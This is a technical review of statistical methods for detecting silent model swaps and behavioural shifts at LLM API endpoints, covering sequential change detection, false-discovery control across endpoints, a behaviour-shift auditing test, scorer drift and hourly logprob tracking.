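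No schedule can entirely avoid the growth in delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that, for late changes, the best achievable delay under a lifetime limit on false alarms is about log(T)/KL, where T is the time of the change. Saha and Ramdas identify another problem when the auditor doesn't know the approved model's distribution and would accept any steady distribution as unchanged. If the answers before a swap happen to resemble the new model's, the test might never raise an alarm. Even a tiny chance of an infinite delay makes the average delay infinite, so they give delays that hold with high probability instead of average delays.

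A lifetime promise makes sense if a single false alarm would be intolerable. But most approvals expire and most models leave the market, so a fixed period matching the approval is probably better for a regulator.

### From one endpoint to 189

False alarms add up across endpoints. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that if the auditor restarts the test after each false alarm, false alarms on an endpoint occur at a rate of 1/ARL. To have one false alarm a year over 189 endpoints, the auditor needs an ARL of 189 years on each, or about 1.66 million hourly answers. The delay for the large change is then log(1,660,000)/0.368, or about 39 hours, which is eight more than for a single endpoint with a ten-year ARL. For the small change, the delay is 119 days instead of 95.

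Expected false-alarm counts add up across endpoints even if the endpoints are not independent. Dependence does affect the timing, because a fault at one provider could set off alarms on a dozen of its endpoints in one afternoon, followed by years without any.

A regulator who publishes a list of changed endpoints may care more about how much of the list is wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false entries:

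FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

where R is the number of endpoints on the list and V is the number of those that have not changed. It seems natural to require an FDR of at most 5% whenever the regulator chooses to publish. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, proved that no test with a finite ARL can meet this requirement. Suppose no endpoint ever changes. With a finite ARL, an alarm eventually comes, and a regulator who publishes at that moment publishes a list that is entirely false. The FDR at that moment is 100%, however long the wait was.

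Holding the FDR below 100% at every possible publication time therefore requires a positive chance of never raising an alarm, as the lifetime promise does. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe methods that control the FDR by raising their thresholds over time, and note that the detection delay can be large when a change comes late. No fixed limit on the delay can then hold for every changepoint.

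A weaker guarantee keeps the FDR at or below 5% at any hour fixed in advance. It is compatible with ordinary monitoring but does not hold when an alarm determines when to publish. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 unchanging streams over 400 time steps, and a method with this guarantee made a false first report in 91% of runs.

### Error over patience

Their alternative is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Error over patience (EOP) is

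EOP = the largest value, over all changepoints and all publication times τ, of FDR(τ) / E[τ]

The publication time may depend on the answers from every endpoint, but its expected value must be finite. If the EOP is at most α, the FDR is at most αB under any publication rule that waits at most B hours on average. A regulator who wants an FDR of at most 5% and will publish within a year (8,760 hours) sets α to 0.05/8,760.

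To do this, Dandapanthula and Ramdas run one e-detector on each of the K endpoints. Every hour, the auditor sorts the scores from highest to lowest, finds the largest r for which the r-th highest score is at least K/(αr), and lists the top r endpoints. They call the procedure e-d-BH, after the Benjamini-Hochberg method for controlling the FDR.

The proof is short. If the list has R entries, each entry has a score of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that score. Each false entry adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/K times the total score of the unchanged endpoints. An e-detector on an unchanged endpoint has an expected score of at most E[τ], and at most K endpoints are unchanged, so the FDR is at most αE[τ]. The endpoints need not be independent, but each bet must remain fair given the past answers from all the endpoints, not just the one it is placed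 on.

With 189 endpoints and a false-alarm budget of 5% over a year, an endpoint that changes alone must reach a score of about 33 million, which takes 47 hours for the large change. If ten endpoints change together and gather evidence at the same pace, each must reach 3.3 million, and the delay falls to about 41 hours. In simulations where 50 of 100 streams changed, e-d-BH took 77 observations on average to list 80% of the changed streams. The e-d-Bonferroni procedure, which uses the threshold K/α for every stream, took 112. Separate tests that ignored the number of streams took 68, but raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs where nothing changed.

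The lower threshold protects honest providers less when other providers cheat. If no endpoint changes, the settings above give an expected wait of at least 20 years before the first false entry. With nine real swaps on the list, that guaranteed minimum falls to two years, because one false name among ten makes up only a tenth of the list. The accuracy of the other nine entries does not help the company that is wrongly named. A common threshold limits the expected number of false entries regardless of how many other providers cheat, so it seems the fairer basis for naming companies.

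### Screening first, then confirming

An auditor can screen all the endpoints with a fairly loose test and, after an alarm, run a strict test on new answers from that endpoint before saying anything in public.

Suppose screening raises one false alarm a month across the 189 endpoints, and the confirmation test wrongly accepts one in a thousand of these. A false finding then occurs about once every 1,000 months, or 83 years. Screening needs an average run length (ARL) of 189 months on each endpoint, which gives a detection delay of 32 hours for the large change. Confirmation can use a single e-process that starts at 1 and must reach 1,000, which takes about 19 more answers.

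At one answer an hour, screening and confirmation together take 51 hours, the same as a single test that raises a false alarm every 83 years, because the logarithms of the two thresholds add up. Probing faster after an alarm saves time. For the small change, the single test would take about 156 days, while screening takes 98 days and confirmation at 24 answers an hour takes between two and three more. The auditor needs to probe faster only on the few endpoints under suspicion.

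The second stage must use new answers because an unchanged endpoint reaches it only when its screening answers happen to look unusual. Counting those answers again would invalidate the one-in-a-thousand figure.

Collecting new answers for confirmation doesn't help if screening and confirmation share the same fault. If a poor reference sample led the auditor to estimate the old probability of A as 0.45 when it was really 0.5, screening would eventually raise a false alarm, and confirmation would uphold it after about 1,400 answers. A trusted copy of the weights avoids this problem. Without one, the auditor should set aside separate prompts for confirmation and collect their reference samples at the start, because it will be too late after an alarm. Confirmation should also cover a full week if the endpoint may follow a weekly cycle.

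The auditor needs a deadline for closing a case. At 24 independent answers an hour, a week of confirmation would miss the small change less than 2% of the time. But a provider that swapped the model for two days and then restored it would pass, because the new answers would come from the approved model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a field study that could also miss a brief swap, because it counted a change only if the outputs stayed on each side of a threshold for at least four days. The auditor should therefore keep a record of unconfirmed alarms, even though they don't justify a finding.

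### A false accusation against a missed swap

How strict the false-alarm budget should be depends partly on how often providers change their models. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint. At that rate, 189 endpoints would have about 163 changes a year, and if screening caught them all, its 12 false alarms would be about 7% of all alarms. If real changes were ten times rarer, the same 12 would be about 42%. Confirming alarms therefore matters most when providers rarely change their models.

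The auditor can also put the two harms on one scale. Let f be the harm of a false alarm, measured in hours of undetected swap, and let λ be the number of real changes per hour. The expected harm per hour is roughly

f / ARL + λ × log(ARL) / KL

and is smallest when ARL = f × KL / λ. Suppose a false accusation is as bad as 1,000 hours of an undetected swap, or about six weeks. With 0.86 changes a year, the best ARL for each endpoint is about 430 years if the changes are large, but only about six years if they are small. Extra strictness costs a few hours of delay in one case and weeks in the other.

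Nobody can measure f precisely, and the harms fall on different people, since a false accusation hurts the provider and a missed swap hurts its customers. For large changes this uncertainty hardly matters, because multiplying f by ten adds only six hours to the delay. The value of f also differs between the two stages, which is a good reason to set their thresholds separately. A false screening alarm leads to some extra queries, but a false public finding could drive away a company's customers.

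### Restarting after an alarm

If confirmation fails, the auditor resets the score to zero and resumes with the same reference sample. Under an ARL promise, the expected time to the next false alarm is the same as at the start. A lifetime promise would be broken if the auditor allowed a new 5% false-alarm probability after every alarm. The auditor could instead allot 2.5% to the first run, 1.25% to the second, and so on. Each restart then adds about two hours to the detection delay for the large change and six days for the small one.

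With the screening rate above, the chance that even one of the 189 endpoints would have three false alarms in one year is below 1%. An auditor who sees three unconfirmed alarms on one endpoint in a year should therefore suspect a bad reference sample, a cycle in the service, or a change too small or too brief for the confirmation test to detect.

After confirming a change, the auditor still needs the old reference sample to check whether the provider has restored the approved model. It also needs a new sample from the model now running to detect another swap, and it will be less able to detect one while collecting that sample. An auditor who keeps only the old sample will get repeated alarms from the same swap. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) counts a detection as false if no change has occurred since the previous detection, so every alarm after the first would be false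 by that standard.

Continuously replacing the reference sample with recent answers would avoid the repeated alarms. But Song warns that the difference between the reference and current answers vanishes once both come from the new model, so a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may miss the change.

Restarting also weakens the guarantees for lists of endpoints. Dandapanthula and Ramdas allow each endpoint one change and bound errors only in the current list. They leave open how to count errors when an auditor permanently removes endpoints or follows them through several changes. A regulator that keeps a permanent public register would do better to limit the expected number of false findings per year, because it can add those expected numbers across restarts.

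## Testing whether a certified model still behaves the same

A regulator that approved a chatbot because it rarely produces abuse may not mind a model swap that leaves the rate of abuse unchanged, but it would mind a routine update that raised the rate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for detecting such changes in behavior. The test is meant for developers who keep fine-tuning a model and worry about side effects, and for regulators that certified a model and can now reach it only through an API.

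A program gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating. The test compares the certified model's scores with the current model's and uses no other information about the answers.

### One round of the test

In each round, the auditor sends the same new prompt to the certified model and the current model and scores both answers. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into another number. The network has trained only on earlier rounds, and it gives higher numbers to scores that look typical of the certified model. The auditor's wealth starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by

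S = 1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)

The auditor then retrains the network on all the rounds so far. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If the two models behave alike, φ has the same average for both, so the expected multiplier is 1 whatever the network has learned. The wealth is therefore an e-process, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The network's outputs must stay between −c and c, for some fixed c below 0.5, so that no bet can lose all the wealth.

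As an invented example, suppose the bound is 0.2 and the network scores harmless answers 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. When only the new model's answer is toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. When only the old model's answer is toxic, the wealth shrinks to 0.6 of its value. Otherwise it stays the same. If the old model gives toxic answers to 5% of prompts and the new one to 15%, the logarithm of the wealth rises by about 0.026 per prompt, and the alarm comes after about 120 prompts. A real test would take longer because the network first has to learn which scores to bet on.

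### Changes too small to matter

Given enough prompts, this test would raise an alarm over a rise in toxicity from 5% to 5.1%. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest average difference, φ(old) − φ(new), that any permitted network can produce. In the example, this distance is 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.04. The auditor divides each round's multiplier by exp(ε). If the distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the false-alarm guarantee holds for every change within the tolerance.

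The tolerance also slows detection of larger changes, because the test subtracts ε from the logarithm of the wealth at every prompt. With ε = 0.01, the change in the example takes about 195 prompts to detect instead of 120. With ε = 0.03, the distance of 0.04 is still above the tolerance, but even the best permitted bet loses money on average, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. Richter and colleagues state that a winning bet exists whenever the distance exceeds ε, but the example shows that this is false when the distance is only slightly above ε. A regulator can therefore rely on the test only to detect changes well beyond the tolerance.

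Choosing ε is hard because the distance has no natural unit and depends on the prompts, the score and the network. Richter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance for a change everyone accepts as harmless and using that as the tolerance. With toxicity as the score, changing the temperature and other sampling settings of Meta's Llama 3 8B gave a distance of 0.0038, while retraining it to refuse fewer requests gave 0.076. At certification, a regulator could measure this distance for each kind of change it would allow without a new approval.

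This approach can produce a very loose tolerance. On a translation task with the larger Llama 3 70B, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average quality score from 0.079 to 0.121 and produced a distance of 0.0604. Richter and colleagues used that distance as the tolerance and replaced Llama with Aya-23-35B, a model from a different developer, which scored 0.123. The test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. That may well have been the correct result under this tolerance, but an auditor looking for model swaps would have missed one.

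The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the altered models in the toxicity experiments, the estimate kept rising until the network had trained on the entire prompt collection. If the estimate is too low, the tolerance will be stricter than the regulator intended, and harmless changes may set off alarms.

To show that a model's behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, an auditor needs an equivalence test, because a monitor may raise no alarm only because it has too little data. An equivalence test starts by assuming a change at least as large as some bound and looks for evidence against it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used such tests when repeating a fairness audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after a year. The tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in standardised effect size for five of nine group comparisons, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 or more for any of them.

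### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove its safety training, which gave ten altered checkpoints per model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings, and the scores came from Perspective API, a toxicity rater run by Google's Jigsaw subsidiary.

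Each checkpoint was compared with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per run, with α = 0.05 and zero tolerance. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original, almost 80% of runs raised an alarm. More distant checkpoints were detected with fewer prompts.

To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. With only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm each. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself 24 times, and only two of those 240 runs raised an alarm, which is more reassuring.

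In another experiment, closer to a regulator's concerns, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of ordinary tasks that had nothing to do with making it toxic. Average toxicity rose, and with the tolerance set at 0.0038, the test detected all five versions in every run. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than the version deliberately trained to refuse less.

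The test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on rare trigger inputs. The experiments also do not show how well it works as a continuous monitor, because the model had already changed by the first prompt and the certified version was always available for comparison.

### When the certified model is no longer available

A regulator without a copy of the weights loses access to the certified model once the provider replaces it, so it has to collect that model's answers in advance for comparison.

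The safest method is to store one answer to each of many prompts and use each answer only once. Each round then works as it would with a live model, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Five years of hourly monitoring would need 43,800 stored answers. That seems affordable if the answers are short, but the auditor has to pay for all of them at the start.

Reusing a smaller store is cheaper but weakens the guarantee. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* compares each new output with the average over one fixed calibration set. The method guarantees a minimum ARL only in the limit as the set grows, and the network must never train on the stored outputs. In simulations, a set of 30 reached the target ARL, while a set of 10 fell short at the highest target, 10,000 observations. The ARL is an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might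 have drawn, so the ARL for the set it has may differ.

The same study tested the method on a real update to an AI tool that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had disclosed only the date of the update. Monitors that learned what to bet on detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One of the learning monitors bet on yes-or-no questions written by a language model, and its questions showed that clinicians less often had to cut unnecessary material from the drafts after the update.

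A regulator does not need the old model if its approval sets a numerical standard. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test whether a system's performance falls below a set threshold for any sufficiently large group of inputs. The auditor may choose each new case in light of earlier results, and sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. This kind of test would not detect a decline that leaves performance above the threshold. A pass is also weak evidence if the auditor is bad at finding inputs that the system handles poorly.

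### Changes that come late

Richter and colleagues' test is a single e-process, so its wealth shrinks while nothing changes. The tolerance, ε, guarantees this. With ε = 0.0038 and one prompt an hour, the logarithm of the wealth falls by at least 33 on average over a year, even if the network places no bets. If toxicity then rises from 5% to 15%, the test takes about 67 days to raise an alarm, compared with about six days if the change happens at the start.

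Starting a new bet at every prompt, as an e-detector does, removes most of this delay but changes the guarantee. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an ARL of only 20 prompts, which is less than a day of hourly monitoring. For an ARL of ten years, the auditor needs a threshold of 87,600. The auditor can instead keep the original guarantee of at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm by shrinking the stakes over time, as with a lifetime budget. The table compares the three designs for a change after one year.

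| Design | Threshold | Promise if nothing changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | 20 | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm ever | 67 days |
| A new bet at every prompt, equal stakes | 87,600 | ARL of at least ten years | 21 days |
| A new bet at every prompt, stakes shrinking as 1/k² | 20 | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm ever | 40 days |

These delays assume that the network is already trained to place the right bet. In practice it has to learn that bet after the change, and if it trains on every past round, its data will include 8,760 rounds in which the model had not yet changed. *Monitoring-by-Betting* therefore first estimates when the change occurred, then trains the network to tell outputs before that point from those after it.

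### Drift in the scoring tool

The scoring tool can change too. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API in February 2023. The text was the same, but the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 in the published data, which dates from 2020 or earlier, to 11,676. An auditor who compared new scores with scores saved in 2020 could have concluded that an unchanged model had become safer, or missed a real rise in toxicity.

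Jigsaw did not announce every update to Perspective API. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool and criticises Jigsaw for retraining it without a change log or fixed versions that researchers could keep using. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, so nobody will be able to score new answers with it.

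An auditor can avoid much of this problem by storing the text of the old answers instead of their scores. In each round, the auditor scores the old and new answers together with the current scorer. If the model has not changed, any drift in the scorer affects both answers alike and the bet remains fair, even if the auditor has switched scorers. But the auditor would have to measure the tolerance again after a switch, because the distance depends on the scorer.

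This solution doesn't work when the auditor compares new scores with a fixed standard, because there are no old answers to score alongside them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this case for a language model that judges a product's answers. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores anchor items, which are fixed answers that people have already rated. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge has changed. One e-process monitors the product's scores and another monitors the gap on the anchors. If both raise alarms, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the product alarm.

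Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 60 runs per condition. For comparison, Li also ran a common kind of check on the anchor scores, a rolling test at a threshold of 0.05 that is repeated with every new score without correcting for the repetition. The rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in the first dataset and 67% in the second, compared with 3% in both for the anchor e-process.

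Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. With 200 anchors and one anchor scored for every five items, the e-process detected the new judge in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. Detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 items, the e-process detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

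The product monitor checked only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have made the product look worse. In Li's harder test, the original judge was instructed to mark more strictly. With the longest waiting period, 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the problem in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product, which was not part of the verdict. A regulator that got this verdict would still have to recheck the model with a working scorer.

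Using too few anchors could lead a regulator to accuse a provider of degrading a model that had not changed. In a simulation in which the judge became much stricter, Li used 50 anchors, scored one anchor for every 20 items and allowed a waiting period of 50. The rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 98 of 120 runs on the first dataset, and half of the 120 runs had no decline in the product.

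A simpler precaution is to run an openly released scorer on the auditor's own machines and never update it. The auditor would still need new human ratings from time to time, because people's views of what counts as toxic also change.

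## Hourly tracking of log probabilities at 189 endpoints

Behavioural tests need whole answers, sometimes hundreds, and a tool to score them. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has changed needs much less if the API returns log probabilities (logprobs). Chauvin and colleagues presented such a method, called logprob tracking, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" once an hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens.

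They wanted a method cheap enough to run on many endpoints for a long time. An earlier project, DailyBench, asked five models benchmark questions four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because the queries cost $5 a day.

### One letter in, one token out

The letter "x" works as a probe even for changes unrelated to it, because retraining or quantizing a model usually alters nearly all of its weights, which shifts the probabilities a little on almost any prompt. One request also returns up to 20 logprobs, which carry far more information than one sampled word.

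To compare two periods, the auditor averages each token's logprob over each period. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n different tokens appeared in the readings, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The API returns only the top of the list, so a token may be missing from some readings. Its logprob cannot be higher than the lowest one on the list, so Chauvin and colleagues fill the gap with that lowest value. Suppose an API returns three tokens. A and B are on the list throughout, C is third in the first period, and D is third in the second. (The figures are invented.)

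| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| B | −1.48 | −1.32 | 0.16 |
| C | −2.52 | −2.66 (filled in) | 0.14 |
| D | −2.52 (filled in) | −2.66 | 0.14 |

Here S = 0.54/4 = 0.135, so a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 1.14. Filling gaps this way is cautious, because the statistic counts only the 0.14 between the two lowest values even though C may have fallen much further.

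A permutation test then gives the p-value. Ten readings from each period make twenty, which can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so the software tries only a random selection of them.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Providers rarely confirm what they changed, so Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. Their benchmark, TinyChange, produces 58 altered copies of an open model. Some copies are fine-tuned, either in the ordinary way or with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have weights removed, either the smallest ones or a random selection. Within each type of alteration, the strength doubles from one copy to the next. Fine-tuning, for example, ranges from 1 to 512 steps, each using one real conversation between a user and GPT-4.

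They applied this to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered copies. They mixed their prompts with unrelated requests so that batching would disturb the logprobs as it does on a busy service. Each test compared ten readings from the original model with ten more from either the original or an altered copy.

Each method's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test statistic is higher for a randomly chosen changed pair than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

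| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a good deal, so the overall scores are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. The difference is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 on copies with about a thousandth of their weights removed, while the algebra questions reached that score only when a sixteenth were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Chauvin and colleagues also report that their method reliably detects a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. When they reran the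 benchmark on nine models for *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, logprob tracking again did better than the methods that use only text.

The choice of prompt hardly affected the AUC. Of the 16 prompts tried, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved it by about one percentage point over the letter "x".

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour for a year, at the study's GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A full benchmark test uses 20 requests, so running one every hour without reusing earlier readings would cost about $2.80 a year. The other two costs also cover one round of sampling per hour, so the comparison is fair.

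An AUC is a poor guide to false alarms in long-term monitoring, though. It averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones, while an hourly monitor with an ARL of ten years needs a very strict one. Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, which is too few to show how many changes the method would catch at a rate of one false alarm in tens of thousands of tests.

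All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the update, which they measured on the smallest model as the distance between the old and new weights. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one step of LoRA by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, because it uses the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) for both, and developers usually set a higher rate for LoRA. Still, LoRA is a common way to customise a model, so an auditor shouldn't assume that methods able to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning can also detect a single step of LoRA.

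### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
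| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of these rates rest on too few events to rank the providers. OpenAI's observed rate of zero, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 a year. The events also may not be independent, since one software update could affect several of a provider's endpoints. The total of 37 changes counts two of them twice, because each appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

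Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues note that users might expect these models to be more stable because their weights are public. Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the imbalance. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served the closed models and the other seven providers served the open ones, the rates were about 0.3 changes a year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones. The gap may reflect how hosting companies run their services more than the models themselves. One of the three changes to closed models was to OpenAI's GPT-4o served by Azure, while OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes.

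In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about changes they had suspected earlier. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Neither reply confirms or rules out a particular change.

The 37 are therefore not a count of silent model swaps. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. At the other extreme, a different token became the most likely reply from DeepSeek-R1 at Crusoe, which is harder to dismiss as cosmetic.

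### The alarm rule

In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues raised alarms using thresholds on S instead of the permutation test. For every hour, they calculated S between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. They counted a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

The first condition is strict because an S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly have a smaller effect, so the field study could have missed many changes as small as those the method detected in the benchmark.

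The second condition does not rule out false alarms. If the values of S were independent and normally distributed, the chance of one lying 12 standard deviations above the mean would be about 2 in 10³³. But successive values share 47 of their 48 readings, so 100 of them hold little more information than three separate comparisons. A standard deviation estimated from so little data can easily be too small.

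The rule therefore has no known ARL, and without confirmed changes to check against, nobody can say what share of the 37 were false alarms. Over 42.8 endpoint-years, an ARL of ten years would produce about four false alarms, and an ARL of 14 months would produce all 37. The 14-month figure is hard to reconcile with the results for OpenAI, whose endpoints would then have had about six false alarms instead of none. But logprobs may be noisier at other providers, so the ARL there could still be that short.

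The published description also doesn't specify which 100 values to use for the running mean and standard deviation, so an auditor who copies the rule has to choose them. The current value can't be one of them, because no value can lie more than about ten standard deviations above the mean of a set of 100 that includes it. The 100 values just before it are also a poor choice, because S climbs gradually after a swap and the first few raised values inflate the standard deviation. From the fourth hour on, the current value would be less than 12 standard deviations above the mean, however large the change. Leaving out the most recent day of values avoids this problem.

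### How the windows set the delay

S peaks at a value D 24 hours after a swap, when one window holds only readings from the old model and the other only readings from the new one. An hour after the swap, the recent window holds one new reading and 23 old ones, so S is about D/24. It climbs by D/24 an hour until the peak, then falls back to its usual level by hour 48, when both windows hold only new readings.

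S therefore passes 1.0 about 24/D hours after the swap, which is 6 hours for a D of 4, 12 hours for a D of 2 and 20 hours for a D of 1.2. If D is 0.9, the alarm never goes off, because old evidence drops out as the windows move on. A shorter window would catch large changes sooner, while a longer one would average out more noise and so allow a lower threshold. Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the auditor doesn't know.

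Comparing one day with the next cancels out any regular daily cycle, because each window contains every hour of the day once. Weekly cycles can still affect the result, since the rule compares Saturday with Friday.

This monitoring can miss gradual changes. If a provider moved its traffic to a new model evenly over 20 days, neighbouring days would differ by only a twentieth of D, so even a D of 10 would raise no alarm.

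### Using the same readings in a sequential test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement. An e-detector would also work and would supply the missing ARL. Saha and Ramdas give one that needs neither a reference sample nor a guess about the new model. It assumes the noise in each reading has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The auditor could follow the logprob of the likeliest token. For a candidate old average θ, a bet that has run for n readings with an average of x̄ is worth

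M = exp( ρ²n²(x̄ − θ)² / (2(1 + ρ²σ²n)) ) / √(1 + ρ²σ²n)

where ρ is a positive number that the auditor fixes in advance. The bet gains value when the readings stray from θ in either direction. The auditor adds up the bets from all starting hours, as in the Shiryaev-Roberts test, repeats this for every possible θ, and keeps the lowest total. If even the lowest total reaches 87,600, no single steady average explains the readings well, and the auditor raises an alarm. The ARL is at least ten years.

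Suppose σ is 0.05 and the auditor sets ρ to 1/σ, or 20. After a year of monitoring, a swap moves the average logprob from −1.00 to −1.05, which lowers the token's probability from 36.8% to 35.0%. The alarm should come after roughly 27 hours. A shift of 0.02 would take about a week to detect. The field study's rule would miss both shifts, since its threshold is 20 times the larger one. To use all 20 tokens, the auditor could run one detector for each and average their scores. If only one token's logprob moved, averaging would delay the first alarm by at most about six hours.

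The guarantee fails if σ is set too low or if the readings depend on one another, as they may when they are taken during the same busy afternoon or come from the same group of chips. The auditor could instead give the detector one average per day, which removes the daily cycle and most of the short-term dependence. The threshold for a ten-year ARL also drops to about 3,650, because the auditor now counts in days. If the daily averages vary as little as averages of independent readings would, the detector takes about two days to catch the larger shift and about six to catch the smaller one.

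### What the letter "x" cannot reveal

Some changes don't affect the first token of a reply. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and the reply to "x" would still start the same way. A new filter for dangerous requests probably wouldn't affect the reply to "x" either. If a provider sends easy and hard questions to different models, "x" tests only the model that handles easy ones.

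To hide a swap, a provider could also look for accounts that send "x" every hour and keep serving them the old model, or it could store old logprobs and return those. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing logprobs for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that storing a few would only lead auditors to use longer, slightly more expensive prompts. Stored logprobs would also be identical to the last digit from one query to the next, which real ones rarely are, although a provider could disguise this by adding noise.

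### Which endpoints return logprobs

Logprob tracking works only on endpoints that return logprobs, and most don't. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of OpenRouter endpoints did (164 of the 710 that gave a valid answer, out of 813 listed). Fireworks and Azure returned five logprobs per token, xAI eight, and the other providers 20. The 37 changes therefore come from an unusually open part of the market, and endpoints elsewhere may change at a different rate.

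Providers can also restrict access during monitoring. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models. Its own API still accepted requests for one token. Paying for 16 tokens an hour would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which an auditor could easily afford, but monitoring software that requested one token would have stopped working within the hour.

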